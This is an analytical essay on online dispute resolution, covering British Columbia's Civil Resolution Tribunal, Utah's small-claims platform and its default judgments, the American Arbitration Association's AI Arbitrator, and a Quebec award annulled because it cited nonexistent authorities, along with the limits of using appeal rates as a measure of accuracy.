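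Its backlog has grown since then. Open small claims rose from 4,589 in March 2025 to 6,735 in the 2026 monthly report, about a year's work at that month's pace. Members are deciding more cases, though. Subtracting the annual report's running totals from those in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT*, which go up to March 2026, gives roughly 2,150 decisions on the merits in 2025/26, up from 1,598 the year before. (This is a derived figure, and the two sets of totals may not use identical categories.)

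### What 28 survey answers can show

The Civil Resolution Tribunal surveys its users every month. Its *Participant Survey* (2026) had 28 responses in August. Earlier rounds had 44 in December 2025, 46 in February 2026, 50 in both March and May, and 41 in June. Each time, the tribunal reported that satisfaction "remains strong in most areas".

Suppose half of the 28 people in August had said that the process was fair. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

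1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.185,

or roughly 18 points either way. The true figure could then be anything from about 32 to 68 percent, even if the 28 were a random sample of users. With 50 answers the margin is still 14 points. A fall from 60 to 50 percent between two months would therefore mean very little.

Pooling the 487 answers the tribunal collected over the full 2024/25 year reduces the margin of error to about 4 percentage points. Eighty percent of respondents felt the tribunal had treated them fairly, 75 percent would recommend it, and 51 percent thought it had handled their dispute in good time, down from 67 percent two years earlier.

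The larger sample is still biased by who replies. The tribunal sent about 11,000 invitations, and about 96 percent went unanswered. If only 60 percent of those who did not reply felt fairly treated, the figure for everyone would be 61 percent instead of 80. Applicants made up 71 percent of those who replied and respondents only 20 percent, although every dispute has at least one of each. People who lost by default are probably the hardest to reach.

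The survey also misses much of the reaction to members' decisions, because the tribunal invites people whose case is "being prepared for a final decision", apparently before they know who won. That timing is reasonable for measuring procedural justice, since the result can't yet have affected people's answers, but it is poorly suited to learning whether they accept the decision.

The written comments are more useful than the monthly percentages would be, because a designer can act on a comment without knowing how many other participants agree. In June 2026 one participant complained that the process was "closing in on 2 years", and in August another wanted "more person to person contact".

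### Utah's default judgments

Utah's courts built their own platform for small claims and launched it in September 2018. The Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) put every small claim filed in a participating court into the pilot, so the pilot had no randomly chosen comparison group. A defendant has 14 days after receiving the claim to create an account or opt out. If the defendant does neither, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. If both sides join, a human facilitator helps them negotiate by chat.

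Utah's rule that failing to register can lead to an automatic default is harsh. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) found no other system in its survey with such a rule. Elsewhere, the service was voluntary or the case went to an ordinary hearing.

The article follows Samantha Thompson, who had borrowed from a payday lender, a company that makes small loans at very high interest. The summons gave no hearing date. Its warning about registering was in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a case-sensitive, 55-character web address. The next page gave a different address. Thompson missed the warning. Four weeks later the court entered judgment for $671 plus $324 in costs, and the lender could take the money from Thompson's wages.

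Sources disagree on whether defaults became more common under the platform. Justice Himonas of the Utah Supreme Court, who led the project, said in Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* that early figures showed the default rate falling from 71 to 54 percent and the share of defendants who engaged rising from 14 to 25 percent. The Markup analysed court records from West Valley City, one of the pilot courts, and found that defaults had risen from 43 to 59 percent. The sources differ mostly on the baseline, with "before" figures 28 points apart and "after" figures only 5 points apart. They may well use different denominators, such as all filed cases in one and only cases with a served defendant in the other.

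The Markup's analysis is more informative because it separates business plaintiffs from individuals. Defaults rose from 46 to 62 percent in suits by businesses and stayed at about one in five in suits by individuals. The pandemic overlapped with the later months, but if it had kept defendants away, defaults should have risen in both groups. Lenders may still have changed whom they sued. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, defaults fell from 51 to 46 percent, though its records have a gap of almost a year. The evidence supports a real rise in one court dominated by five payday lenders, but not a general rule that online systems increase defaults.

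A usability study helps to explain why people failed to register. Butler, Mauet and colleagues (2020), in *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*, gave eight people in Arizona the court papers and watched them use the platform on their own phones. In a practice run with four others, nobody managed to type in the official web address, so the researchers replaced it with a shorter one for the test itself. Even with the shorter address, only one of the eight registered without help, and three did not understand from the papers that they could register at all, according to Shack's (2020) summary, *Usability Evaluation of Utah’s ODR Platform Provides Insights for Developing Accessible Tools*. The study can identify where people have trouble registering, although its sample is too small to estimate how often they fail.

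Utah's courts did not issue a summons with a shorter web address and a scannable code until February 2022, about a year and a half after the study. The new summons still did not mention the online system until page three.

The National Center for State Courts' *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) was more positive. It reported that there were fewer in-person hearings and that most cases ended five weeks sooner. Speed is a doubtful measure of success here, because a default after 14 days of silence is one of the quickest ways for a case to end.

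In Utah, a defendant who neither registers nor opts out still loses by default. According to minutes in the Utah Supreme Court's *Ad Hoc Committee on High Volume Case Filings* (2026), 37 local courts were using the platform in March, and the state planned to extend it to all local courts by the end of the year.

### Who joins, and who settles

Courts often report the share of cases that settle once both sides have joined. That figure leaves out everyone who stayed away, so it can make a little-used system look successful. The table uses figures from Butler and colleagues for Utah and from The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022) for the other two. For Utah and Michigan, the last column is the product of the first two.

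| Small-claims system | Defendant joined | Settled once both sides joined | Settled, out of all eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 36% | 50%, including voluntary dismissals | About 18% |
| Michigan | About 35% | 54% | About 19% |
| Florida, 9th Judicial Circuit | 21% | About 24% | 5% |

Michigan's online service runs on Matterhorn. The state's mediation office attributed low participation mostly to missing or wrong e-mail addresses, and said some plaintiffs had made addresses up. In-person mediation there settles 70 to 75 percent of cases, well above the online figure. But the two groups differ, because some people who negotiate online could never have come to a mediation session.

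Other small-claims systems did worse. In New Mexico, 2.4 percent of 6,770 cases settled, and the state suspended its service. In California's Stanislaus County, two of 700 cases settled in six months. Traffic cases went much better, and San Joaquin County resolved about 90 percent of those that entered its system. Parking-ticket disputes are simple and the court knows where to find both parties, which is seldom true of disputes over old debts.

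The same selection problem affects a pilot in Collin County, Texas, that Shestowsky and Shack (2022) evaluated in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases*. When both sides used the platform, 73 percent of cases ended without a trial, according to Resolution Systems Institute, but few people took part. Those who did may already have been the most willing to compromise.

The best evidence that online negotiation can reduce defaults comes from Franklin County, Ohio, whose court introduced it in 2016. By the court's figures, defaults in tax cases fell from 54 to 44 percent. In *Platform Procedure*, Prescott and Sanchez (2019) also found a significant fall in defaults among the county's small claims. They argue that people default because taking part costs too much, and online negotiation lowers that cost. If contesting a 200-dollar claim costs 100 dollars in travel and lost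 wages, it makes sense only for someone with a better than even chance of winning, so many people with a fair but uncertain case stay home.

The argument is persuasive, but the study has two weaknesses. Prescott co-founded and partly owns the company that makes the platform, and Sanchez managed the court's small claims division, though they disclose both roles. They also had no measure of how accurate outcomes were, so they inferred greater accuracy from the fall in defaults. But a defendant who owes nothing and settles for half the claim has avoided a default and still has a wrong result.

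No court in these examples randomly assigned cases to online or ordinary handling. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, tried to arrange such trials but could only randomize notices and postcards about the platform. One trial enrolled a single participant in several months. In the other, postcards did not increase use of the platform, but where a platform existed, reminders were unusually effective at getting people to deal with their traffic tickets, whether online or not. Danser and colleagues conclude that the claimed benefits of court ODR "lack empirical proof".

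### England's online money claims

In England and Wales, people can use an online service to claim money, answer or admit a claim, or offer to pay in instalments. A judge decides what the parties still dispute. But if a defendant ignores a claim for a fixed sum, the creditor can obtain judgment administratively, without a judge weighing the claim. In British Columbia, a tribunal member must still make the default decision.

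The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly* (2026) covers the whole county court, including claims that companies file in bulk, so its national figures do not show how well the online service works. In April to June 2026 the courts entered 368,000 judgments, 94 percent of them by default, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. Small claims took an average of 48.5 weeks.

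That 94 percent is a share of judgments, not claims, so it is not comparable to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's 22 percent. The closest match is the tribunal's 49 percent, the share of members' small-claims rulings that were for default or non-compliance. The gap is still large, but it probably reflects the number of bulk debt claims in England more than the quality of either website. The totals also do not compare people who used the online service with similar people who used paper.

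### How intake shapes a decision that a person makes

A judge or tribunal member can weigh only the evidence in the file. Suppose a lender sues 100 people, ten of whom have already repaid the loan. If 36 of the 100 register, as in Utah, and those who have repaid are no more likely to register than the others, about six of the ten will never submit their receipts. The judge will rule wrongly against those six without misjudging the evidence, and a second judge reviewing the same files would not catch the errors.

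The questions on the form affect the people who do take part, because an early answer can count against them even when later evidence contradicts it. Self-represented people may not realize that a box they tick at the start is an admission. In one strata case, a property owner's first response said that the owner had made all the disputed alterations, though other evidence suggested that a previous owner had made some of them. A court later held that the tribunal should have asked about the discrepancy.

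The form also suggests what a reasonable outcome looks like. Utah's platform now leads defendants through plain-language prompts that end in a mediated payment plan. This suits the many borrowers who accept the debt but need time to pay, and members of the state's committee said both debtors and creditors often want such a plan. But a payment plan makes sense only if the money is owed. In the Arizona study, the researchers gave each participant a receipt for a payment. Participants were best at negotiating a payment plan by chat, while several had trouble uploading documents. People using a platform like that may find it easier to agree to a payment plan than to prove they have already paid.

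Human approval at the end is a weak check on such agreements. In most of the American systems that The Markup examined, the software drafts the settlement document and a judge signs it. The judge sees terms that both sides accepted, and would have to question the parties to discover that one had misunderstood a menu. Some courts also let negotiations begin before the plaintiff files a lawsuit. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection and Court Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023) treats that stage separately from disputes after filing and after judgment, which is useful because a deal made before filing may never reach a judge.

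### The case for guided forms

Supporters of guided forms can fairly reply that the traditional process is usually worse than critics imagine. Butler and colleagues cite research showing that over a decade American courts resolved more than 70 percent of debt collection lawsuits by default, mostly without any online system. Paper summonses and morning hearings also shape results, because they exclude people who cannot miss work or do not know what to write. The owner of the company that sued Thompson told The Markup that "very, very rarely did anyone show up" in person, and that borrowers who went online could agree to pay as little as $10 a month. But the same company's default rate rose from 49 to 65 percent under the platform.

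Some evidence suggests that guidance helps those who receive it. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 82 percent of respondents said the tribunal's information had prepared them for the process, although people who found it confusing may have been less likely to answer. More than 99 percent of the tribunal's users chose the online service when telephone, post and in-person help were also available. In Utah, people often logged on outside court hours. Defaults fell in Franklin County, which also suggests a benefit.

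The two views are mostly about different people. Guided forms seem to help those who open them, while the people harmed in Utah never did. A court can therefore keep the form and send anyone who doesn't use it to an ordinary hearing, as other states do, which gives them a second chance to be heard. If there are too many cases for that, someone should at least check that the notice arrived and that the plaintiff has proof of the debt before entering judgment.

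The form should ask whether the defendant owes the money before it offers ways to pay. It should let people correct earlier answers and make uploading a receipt at least as easy as agreeing to pay in instalments. Butler and colleagues also recommend putting key information about the online system prominently on the summons, which costs almost nothing.

Courts should calculate outcome rates as a share of everyone sued, not just those who registered. They could also contact a small random sample of people who defaulted, by telephone or in person, and ask whether they had received the papers and owed the debt. Courts would learn more about the platform from a few hundred of these conversations than from a much larger satisfaction survey of people who managed to log in.

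## Having a human arbitrator sign an award drafted by AI

At the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the member who decides a case also writes the decision. The American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers private arbitrations, now offers a service called the AI Arbitrator, in which software drafts the award and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it, and they argue only on documents, which excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility (Mayer Brown, 2025). By December 2026 the association was also accepting commercial disputes, with the same limits.

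### From filing to signature

Suppose an electrician claims 40,000 dollars from a building contractor for extra wiring. The contractor replies that the contract requires a signed order for any extra work. The electrician has only an e-mail from the site manager asking for the wiring.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the electrician files a short description of the dispute online and pays a $2,500 fee, which covers the association's charges and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to accept the procedure. If the contractor refuses, the electrician gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.

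If the contractor accepts, both sides upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The American Arbitration Association's web page for the product, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the later steps. The software extracts the claims and summarizes each side's documents, and each side confirms or corrects the result. The software then summarizes the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment on the summary. The arbitrator edits the software's account of the key issues and then comments on its analysis of them. The software drafts an award only after these steps, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing.

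The software also picks the arbitrator from the association's national roster, whereas parties in arbitration often choose their own. A party who objects on grounds such as bias gets a different arbitrator.

Under the association's rules, both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", but the association states on its web page that the tool makes no case decisions on its own. These statements are compatible if the arbitrator works through the evidence independently. If the arbitrator instead signs the draft unchanged after a quick read, the AI has in effect decided the case.

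### Learning from 1,500 awards

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division. They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). That is very few awards for training a language model from scratch, so the developers almost certainly adapted an existing one.

Awards show how arbitrators justify a result, but they are less useful for learning whether an arbitrator read the evidence correctly, because an award reports the facts as the arbitrator found them. The system therefore has much the same limit as the eBay model that learned to match customer service agents, whose mistakes counted as right answers. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) adds that awards are often confidential, so the training set may be selective. Outsiders could not tell, for instance, whether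 it favoured contractors or the firms they hire.

Changing the underlying model can also change who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment that gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude the same 99 disputes between consumers and a platform. The versions agreed on 88. Of the other 11, ten switched from the consumer to the platform and one switched the other way, raising the platform's win rate from 86 to 95 percent. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur in about one in 85 experiments. The newer version was stricter about requiring claimants to prove their case with documents.

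The experiment exposes a weakness in case-by-case review, although it did not involve the AI Arbitrator. An arbitrator who sees one draft may find a strict reading of the burden of proof reasonable, and cannot tell that last month's software would have drafted the opposite result. The association can find such a shift only by running old cases through each new version before releasing it, though agreement between versions would not show that either was right.

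### What each check can catch

Letting the parties check the summaries is the most original part of the design. In an ordinary arbitration, the electrician doesn't learn how the arbitrator understood the case until the award arrives. Here, if the software has overlooked the site manager's e-mail, the electrician can say so before anyone decides the case. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than the association's usual arbitrations.

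But the parties see neither the software's analysis of the issues nor the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch an error of reasoning before the award is final. Suppose the draft gives the e-mail no weight because it is not a signed order, but a clause elsewhere in the contract accepts e-mail as a signature. Even if both sides approved an accurate summary of the contract, the electrician will discover the mistake only in the final award. At that point the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

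The current design brings the arbitrator in earlier than the one first described. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, described a review that began once a proposed award existed. The arbitrator now edits the issues first, and so can redirect the software before it has produced several fluent pages in favor of one side. Even so, the arbitrator starts from the software's list of issues. If that list leaves out whether the contractor had paid for earlier extras without a signed order, the omission is easy to miss. Gorer warns that arbitrators may become reviewers of machine output, partly through automation bias.

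The arbitrators also have little time. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, and both the drafting and the final review have to fit into that period. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* asks how arbitrators can check the output properly and still save the time the tool is supposed to save. The fee also limits how long they can spend. If $1,500 of the $2,500 went to an arbitrator charging $375 an hour, it would pay for four hours, which is not long for a construction file.

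McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* gives a tenfold increase in caseload capacity as a goal. Unless the association recruits many more arbitrators, it could reach that goal only by having them spend much less time on each case. Some of that saving is harmless, because arbitrators don't need to type timelines themselves, but they catch mistakes during the hours they spend reading the contract.

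### Do the speed and cost figures agree?

The association has given several estimates of how much time and money the AI Arbitrator saves. Bridget Mary McCormack, then its chief executive, projected the savings in LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), and a month later the association cited early testing. The law firm Gowling WLG reported wider ranges around the launch, and Akin Gump gave the expected length of a case in days.

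| When | Source | Time | Cost | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | LawNext | 25–30% less | 30–50% less | Projection |
| October 2025 | American Arbitration Association | 20–25% less | At least 35% less | Early testing |
| November 2025 | Gowling WLG | 20–35% less | 30–50% less | Association's estimate |
| February 2026 | Akin Gump | 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | Not given in money | Projection |
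| December 2026 | American Arbitration Association | 20–25% less | 35–45% less | "Early results" |

The projection of 30 to 45 days is inconsistent with the 20 to 25 percent reduction the association reported from testing. Cutting 60 to 75 days by that much leaves 45 to 60 days, which overlaps the projection only at 45. A drop from the midpoint of the old range to the midpoint of the projected one, from 67.5 days to 37.5, would be a 44 percent cut, about twice the reported reduction.

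The procedure's timetable also makes 30 to 45 days look optimistic. The contractor has ten business days to respond to the claim. The electrician then has ten to submit evidence, the contractor ten to answer it and the electrician ten to reply. With five more for the award, the total is 45 business days, or 63 calendar days, not counting any time for comments on the summaries. A counterclaim can add another two weeks, and each side can ask for extensions. A case could finish in 45 days only if the parties filed well before their deadlines, and using software to draft the award in minutes doesn't make them file sooner.

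The cost figures are harder to test because the association doesn't say what they include. If they cover only its own fee, $2,500 would be 35 to 45 percent less than an ordinary fee of about $3,850 to $4,550. If they also include lawyers' bills, the saving would depend heavily on how much the parties spend on lawyers. McCormack's projection concerned the cost to the parties, which suggests that lawyers' bills are included.

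None of the early figures can come from a record of completed cases. The October 2025 figures predate the launch, and Quinn Emanuel reported that the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) nevertheless repeated the fall to 30–45 days as something the tool can achieve. On its web page, the association now calls the 20 to 25 percent savings an early result, without saying how many cases produced it. It also advertises the savings for commercial cases, although the results come from construction disputes.

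### No published record of use

The association has not published the number of completed cases, the opt-in rate or how often arbitrators change the drafts. No award had been issued by March 2026, which Quinn Emanuel attributes partly to the need for both sides to consent.

Slow uptake is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the AI Arbitrator. A contractor holding on to $40,000 gains from every month of delay and has no obvious reason to accept a faster procedure. Parties can agree to use the AI Arbitrator in their contract, before either knows who will bring a claim, but disputes under contracts signed since the launch will take time to arise. The association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction based on its own documents. This may persuade some doubters, although a prediction based on only one side's evidence is unreliable.

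When figures appear, they will have the same selection problem as the Texas pilot, because parties who both want a quick decision based on documents probably have simpler disputes than parties who refuse. A fair test would take disputes in which both parties had agreed and randomly assign half to an ordinary arbitrator working from the same kind of file.

The share of drafts that arbitrators change is the most important missing number for oversight, but it would be hard to interpret on its own. If they changed 2 percent, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might not be reading them. To find out which, the association would have to separate corrections of style from changes to who won or how much they got, and then have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

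### Silence, consent and the Dutch e-Court

The American Arbitration Association's original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) started the timetable for submissions once the respondent had answered or the deadline for answering had passed. Read literally, these rules could have put a contractor who ignored the notice into the AI procedure without consenting, even though the association described it as fully opt-in. The February 2026 rules start the timetable only after the respondent has agreed.

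That change matters because an earlier Dutch service ran into trouble over people who did not respond. e-Court, a private company, issued online arbitration awards for unpaid debts, many of them owed to health insurers. The insurers' standard terms allowed them to use e-Court, and customers had a month to choose a state court instead. Software generated the award from the creditor's data, and an arbitrator was formally responsible for it. People disputed how closely the arbitrators examined these awards. A state court had to give permission before a bailiff could collect the money, but it made only a summary check.

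In January 2018, Dutch journalists and debt advisers reported that many consumers had not understood the choice they were given, and that outsiders could find out little about the arbitrators or their methods. A consumer who never responded had in effect accepted private arbitration and then lost by default. In response, the courts withheld permission to enforce e-Court's awards while they sought a Dutch Supreme Court ruling on whether the procedure was lawful. e-Court maintained that it was.

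As with Utah's default judgments, reading the file more carefully would rarely have helped, because the file contained nothing from the consumer. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, a case still goes ahead if a party agrees to the procedure and then submits nothing. But two businesses that have both opted in are much less likely to submit nothing than a consumer who never opened the letter.

### The annulled award in Quebec

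In April 2026 a Canadian court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted by AI. The parties had met at an ordinary half-day hearing, and the arbitrator was not using the AI Arbitrator or any other ODR system.

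In the dispute, a care home called Osman wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in retroactive payments from the public health authority. Its agreement required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ, the association representing the home, sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator ruled that the deadline was valid and dismissed the claim.

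In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court reviewed the authorities cited in the arbitrator's own analysis. Three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The arbitrator also cited an article, attributed to a real legal scholar, that nobody could find. A cited arbitration award did not exist either. The nearest match was a real tribunal decision about a deadline set by statute, which did not support the arbitrator's point about deadlines set by contract. The arbitrator cited nothing else in support of the ruling, and all the other cases in the award appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments.

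The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Justice Sheehan answered that civil cases require proof only on the balance of probabilities, and concluded from the false references that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

That inference goes slightly beyond the evidence. Invented cases are good evidence that a language model wrote part of the award and very good evidence that nobody looked the cases up, but they do not show who decided that the deadline was valid. The arbitrator might have reached that view at the hearing and then asked a language model for cases to support it.

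The court's account of delegation largely answers this objection, because it treats writing the reasons as part of deciding. A judge or arbitrator often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it on paper. The court also gave three other grounds. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's judgment. Arbitrators must keep their deliberations confidential so that an award reflects only their own opinion. People may stop trusting arbitration if they think a machine is deciding.

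The court allowed help from research assistants, clerks, translators and colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting. It also distinguished this case from earlier ones about Chinook, a tool that displays immigration files in a spreadsheet. In those cases, the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision and the tool had only arranged the information.

Some of the court's general remarks about AI are less convincing, though the annulment doesn't depend on them. It said that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which describes a fixed rule much better than a language model. It also said that anything typed into an AI tool enters a database and may reach other users, but whether that happens depends on the tool and its settings.

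### Lesser uses of AI, and correct results

The Quebec court said that an award with some false references, or one drafted with an AI tool, might stand if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court should weigh how serious the breach was, how much it damaged the integrity of the procedure and whether it affected the award. In an ordinary appeal, where judges can examine the merits, a correct decision might stand despite the same breach. Gowling WLG draws the line where something other than the arbitrator takes over the reasoning and writing.

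The annulled award may have reached the right result. The court rejected the care home's other argument, that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the outcome was not certain. The court held that it was enough that a proper check of the cases might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Eight months after the award, it ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

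This means that annulments cannot simply be counted as errors, since an annulled award may still be correct. It is more worrying that a wrong award can stand. The court repeated that it cannot set aside an award merely because the reasoning is bad, even if the result is surprising or legally weak. If the arbitrator had signed an AI draft that cited real cases but misread all of them, the award would probably have stood.

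Some of the court's reasoning would apply less strongly to the AI Arbitrator. Its users agree in advance that software will write the first draft, so they cannot easily complain that they expected something else. It is also less likely to invent cases. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the models work from defined collections of sources and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and the model writes from them. But even with the users' consent, an arbitrator who edits finished reasons doesn't have to build the argument, which is the stage at which, in the court's view, people find out that they were wrong.

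### LaPaglia v. Valve

The American challenge ended before any court considered what the arbitrator had done. James LaPaglia, a consumer and small developer on the gaming platform Steam, had taken its owner, Valve, to arbitration before an American Arbitration Association arbitrator. He later challenged the award in court, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute and had combined several claims without consent. Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, called the court case the first direct judicial test of whether AI-assisted drafting can invalidate an award.

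In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states. The court did not decide whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT or whether that would have mattered. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that a single invented citation would be enough to overturn an award under US federal law. In January 2026 California's Senate voted to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

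LaPaglia's case shows how hard it can be to get a complaint heard. Low-value arbitrations, which the AI Arbitrator was built for, will often fall below the same threshold. The parties may be able to go to a state court instead, but paying a lawyer to challenge a $40,000 award makes sense only with strong evidence that something went wrong.

### Evidence that the arbitrator did the work

Anyone could look up the citations in the Quebec award and find that they were fake, which gave the losing side evidence of excessive reliance on AI. Better software will remove this evidence without making the arbitrator more careful. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance if the citations were real.

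At present, parties who use the AI Arbitrator mostly cannot check the human arbitrator's review of the AI's draft. They do not see the draft, so they cannot compare it with the award. The rules also bar them from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, so they cannot ask how long the review took or which documents the arbitrator opened. Such rules are useful, since arbitrators could hardly work if every loser could question them under oath. But because the draft is also hidden, the signature is almost the only evidence of human review that a party will ever have.

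Showing the parties the whole draft would let them catch errors in its reasoning, but it would invite a second round of argument and might expose the arbitrator's deliberations. A narrower step would be to send them a list of the legal authorities and documents the draft relies on, and give them two days to report any that are missing, false or misdescribed. The electrician could then point out that the list omits the clause accepting e-mail as a signature. The association could also keep every draft with the signed award and publish how often arbitrators changed the winner or the amount, without revealing anything about any single case.

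## Estimating how many decisions are wrong

Having someone decide a sample of cases again would show roughly how many decisions are wrong, whether software or a person made them. Operators seldom publish such checks, so outsiders tend to rely on appeals. They take a low appeal rate as a sign of good decisions and a high reversal rate as a sign of bad ones, but either conclusion can be very wrong.

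### Why few people appeal

Challenges to small claims decisions by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal fell sharply after the province changed its appeal route in 2022. Before then, a party who had taken part in a claim and disliked the decision could file a notice of objection, which cancelled the decision and allowed the parties to start again in the Provincial Court. According to the tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022/2023*, this route closed for decisions issued from 1 July 2022. Parties can now only seek judicial review, in which the province's Supreme Court checks whether the tribunal stayed within its powers and acted fairly and reasonably, without rehearing the dispute.

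In 2021/22, the last full year of the old route, parties filed 110 objections and two petitions for judicial review, against 892 final decisions in small claims. That is a challenge rate of about 13 percent. In 2024/25 they filed 18 petitions against 1,081 final decisions, or 1.7 percent. The tribunal's members surely did not become seven times better at judging small claims in three years. (The rates are approximate, because a petition can attack something other than a final decision. In Canadian Lawyer's *Yates v British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2026), for example, the petitioner in an insurance dispute challenged preliminary rulings and alleged bias.)

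Cost probably explains much of the fall. Under the old route, the Provincial Court of British Columbia (2017) warned, an objector who did worse in court could already face a penalty of up to 20 percent of the tribunal's order, or 600 dollars on an order of 3,000. In a judicial review, the loser may have to pay the other side's costs, according to SupremeCourtBC.ca (2023), and those costs can easily exceed the claim, which is capped at 5,000 dollars. A challenge also takes effort. In the B.C. Court of Appeal case *Stein v. PS Motors Ltd* (2025), Cheryl Stein had lost a petition against a tribunal decision in February 2025 and was still contesting it in November, without a lawyer, against a company that had one.

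Some people do not appeal because they do not know that they can, and others decide that 60 dollars is not worth an evening. A seller who depends on a marketplace may accept a bad ruling for fear of losing the account, whether or not the marketplace would punish an appeal.

The choice of denominator can make the rate look even smaller. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2019/2020 Annual Report* gives 132 objections as 15 percent of final decisions in small claims, and as 2.6 percent of all small claims the tribunal closed. The lower figure fairly shows how little work the tribunal sent back to the courts, but it is a poor appeal rate because settled claims contain no decision to object to, and people who lost by default had had no right to object since January 2019.

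The tribunal's figure of 6 percent for 2022/23 is too low for a different reason. The tribunal divided 54 objections by all 883 final decisions of the year, although only decisions from the first three months were open to objection. Dividing by a quarter of the year's decisions gives about 24 percent. Some objections must have concerned decisions made just before the year began, so the true rate was probably around 20 percent.

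### What a reviewing court looks for

A judge on judicial review assesses whether the decision was reasonable enough to stand, rather than who should have won. The encyclopedia article *Civil Resolution Tribunal* says that the court usually interferes only if the decision is "patently unreasonable", and that a decision with partly flawed reasoning can survive if it is reasonable as a whole. Clicklaw Wikibooks' *Small Claims Appeals (20:XVI)* notes that the standard varies between kinds of case because the courts have struggled to interpret the statute behind it.

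A failed petition is weak evidence that the tribunal got the facts right, because the court can let an order stand without checking them. In one small claim, a homeowner and a contractor disagreed about the quality of a ceiling repair, and the homeowner refused to let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert and ordered the contractor to pay 3,000 dollars. In 2024 the court let the order stand, partly because the contractor had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection. The court did not have to determine whether the ceiling was badly repaired.

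The tribunal publishes the number of petitions but no success rate. Its annual reports for 2022/23 and 2024/25 summarize court challenges to nine of its decisions, and the courts changed or sent back four of them, at least in part. But the tribunal chose which cases to summarize, and eight of the nine were condominium disputes. The other was the small claim about the ceiling.

In one of the four, a condominium's bylaws allowed patio furniture on balconies, and the tribunal ruled that this included an inflatable hot tub. A Supreme Court judge found nothing wrong with that decision, but the Court of Appeal then ruled that the hot tub was not furniture. Counting this as an error by the tribunal assumes that the last court was right. There may be no better standard for deciding what a bylaw means. But whether a parcel arrived is a question of fact, and an appeal body can get that wrong too.

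Disputes over airline compensation show that a lack of challenges can be weak evidence that decisions are correct. According to a Civil Resolution Tribunal ruling, no airline had ever contested the tribunal's power to hear claims for the standard payments that passengers get for delayed or cancelled flights. The tribunal's *BC Court Decision on the CRT’s Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* reports that in October 2025 the Supreme Court held, in a case started by a passengers' organisation, that such claims belonged before a federal agency. The tribunal then appeared to have lacked authority to make a whole class of unchallenged decisions. That changed in August 2026, when the Court of Appeal disagreed with the Supreme Court, as Singh (2026) reported in *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*.

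### Why reversals mislead too

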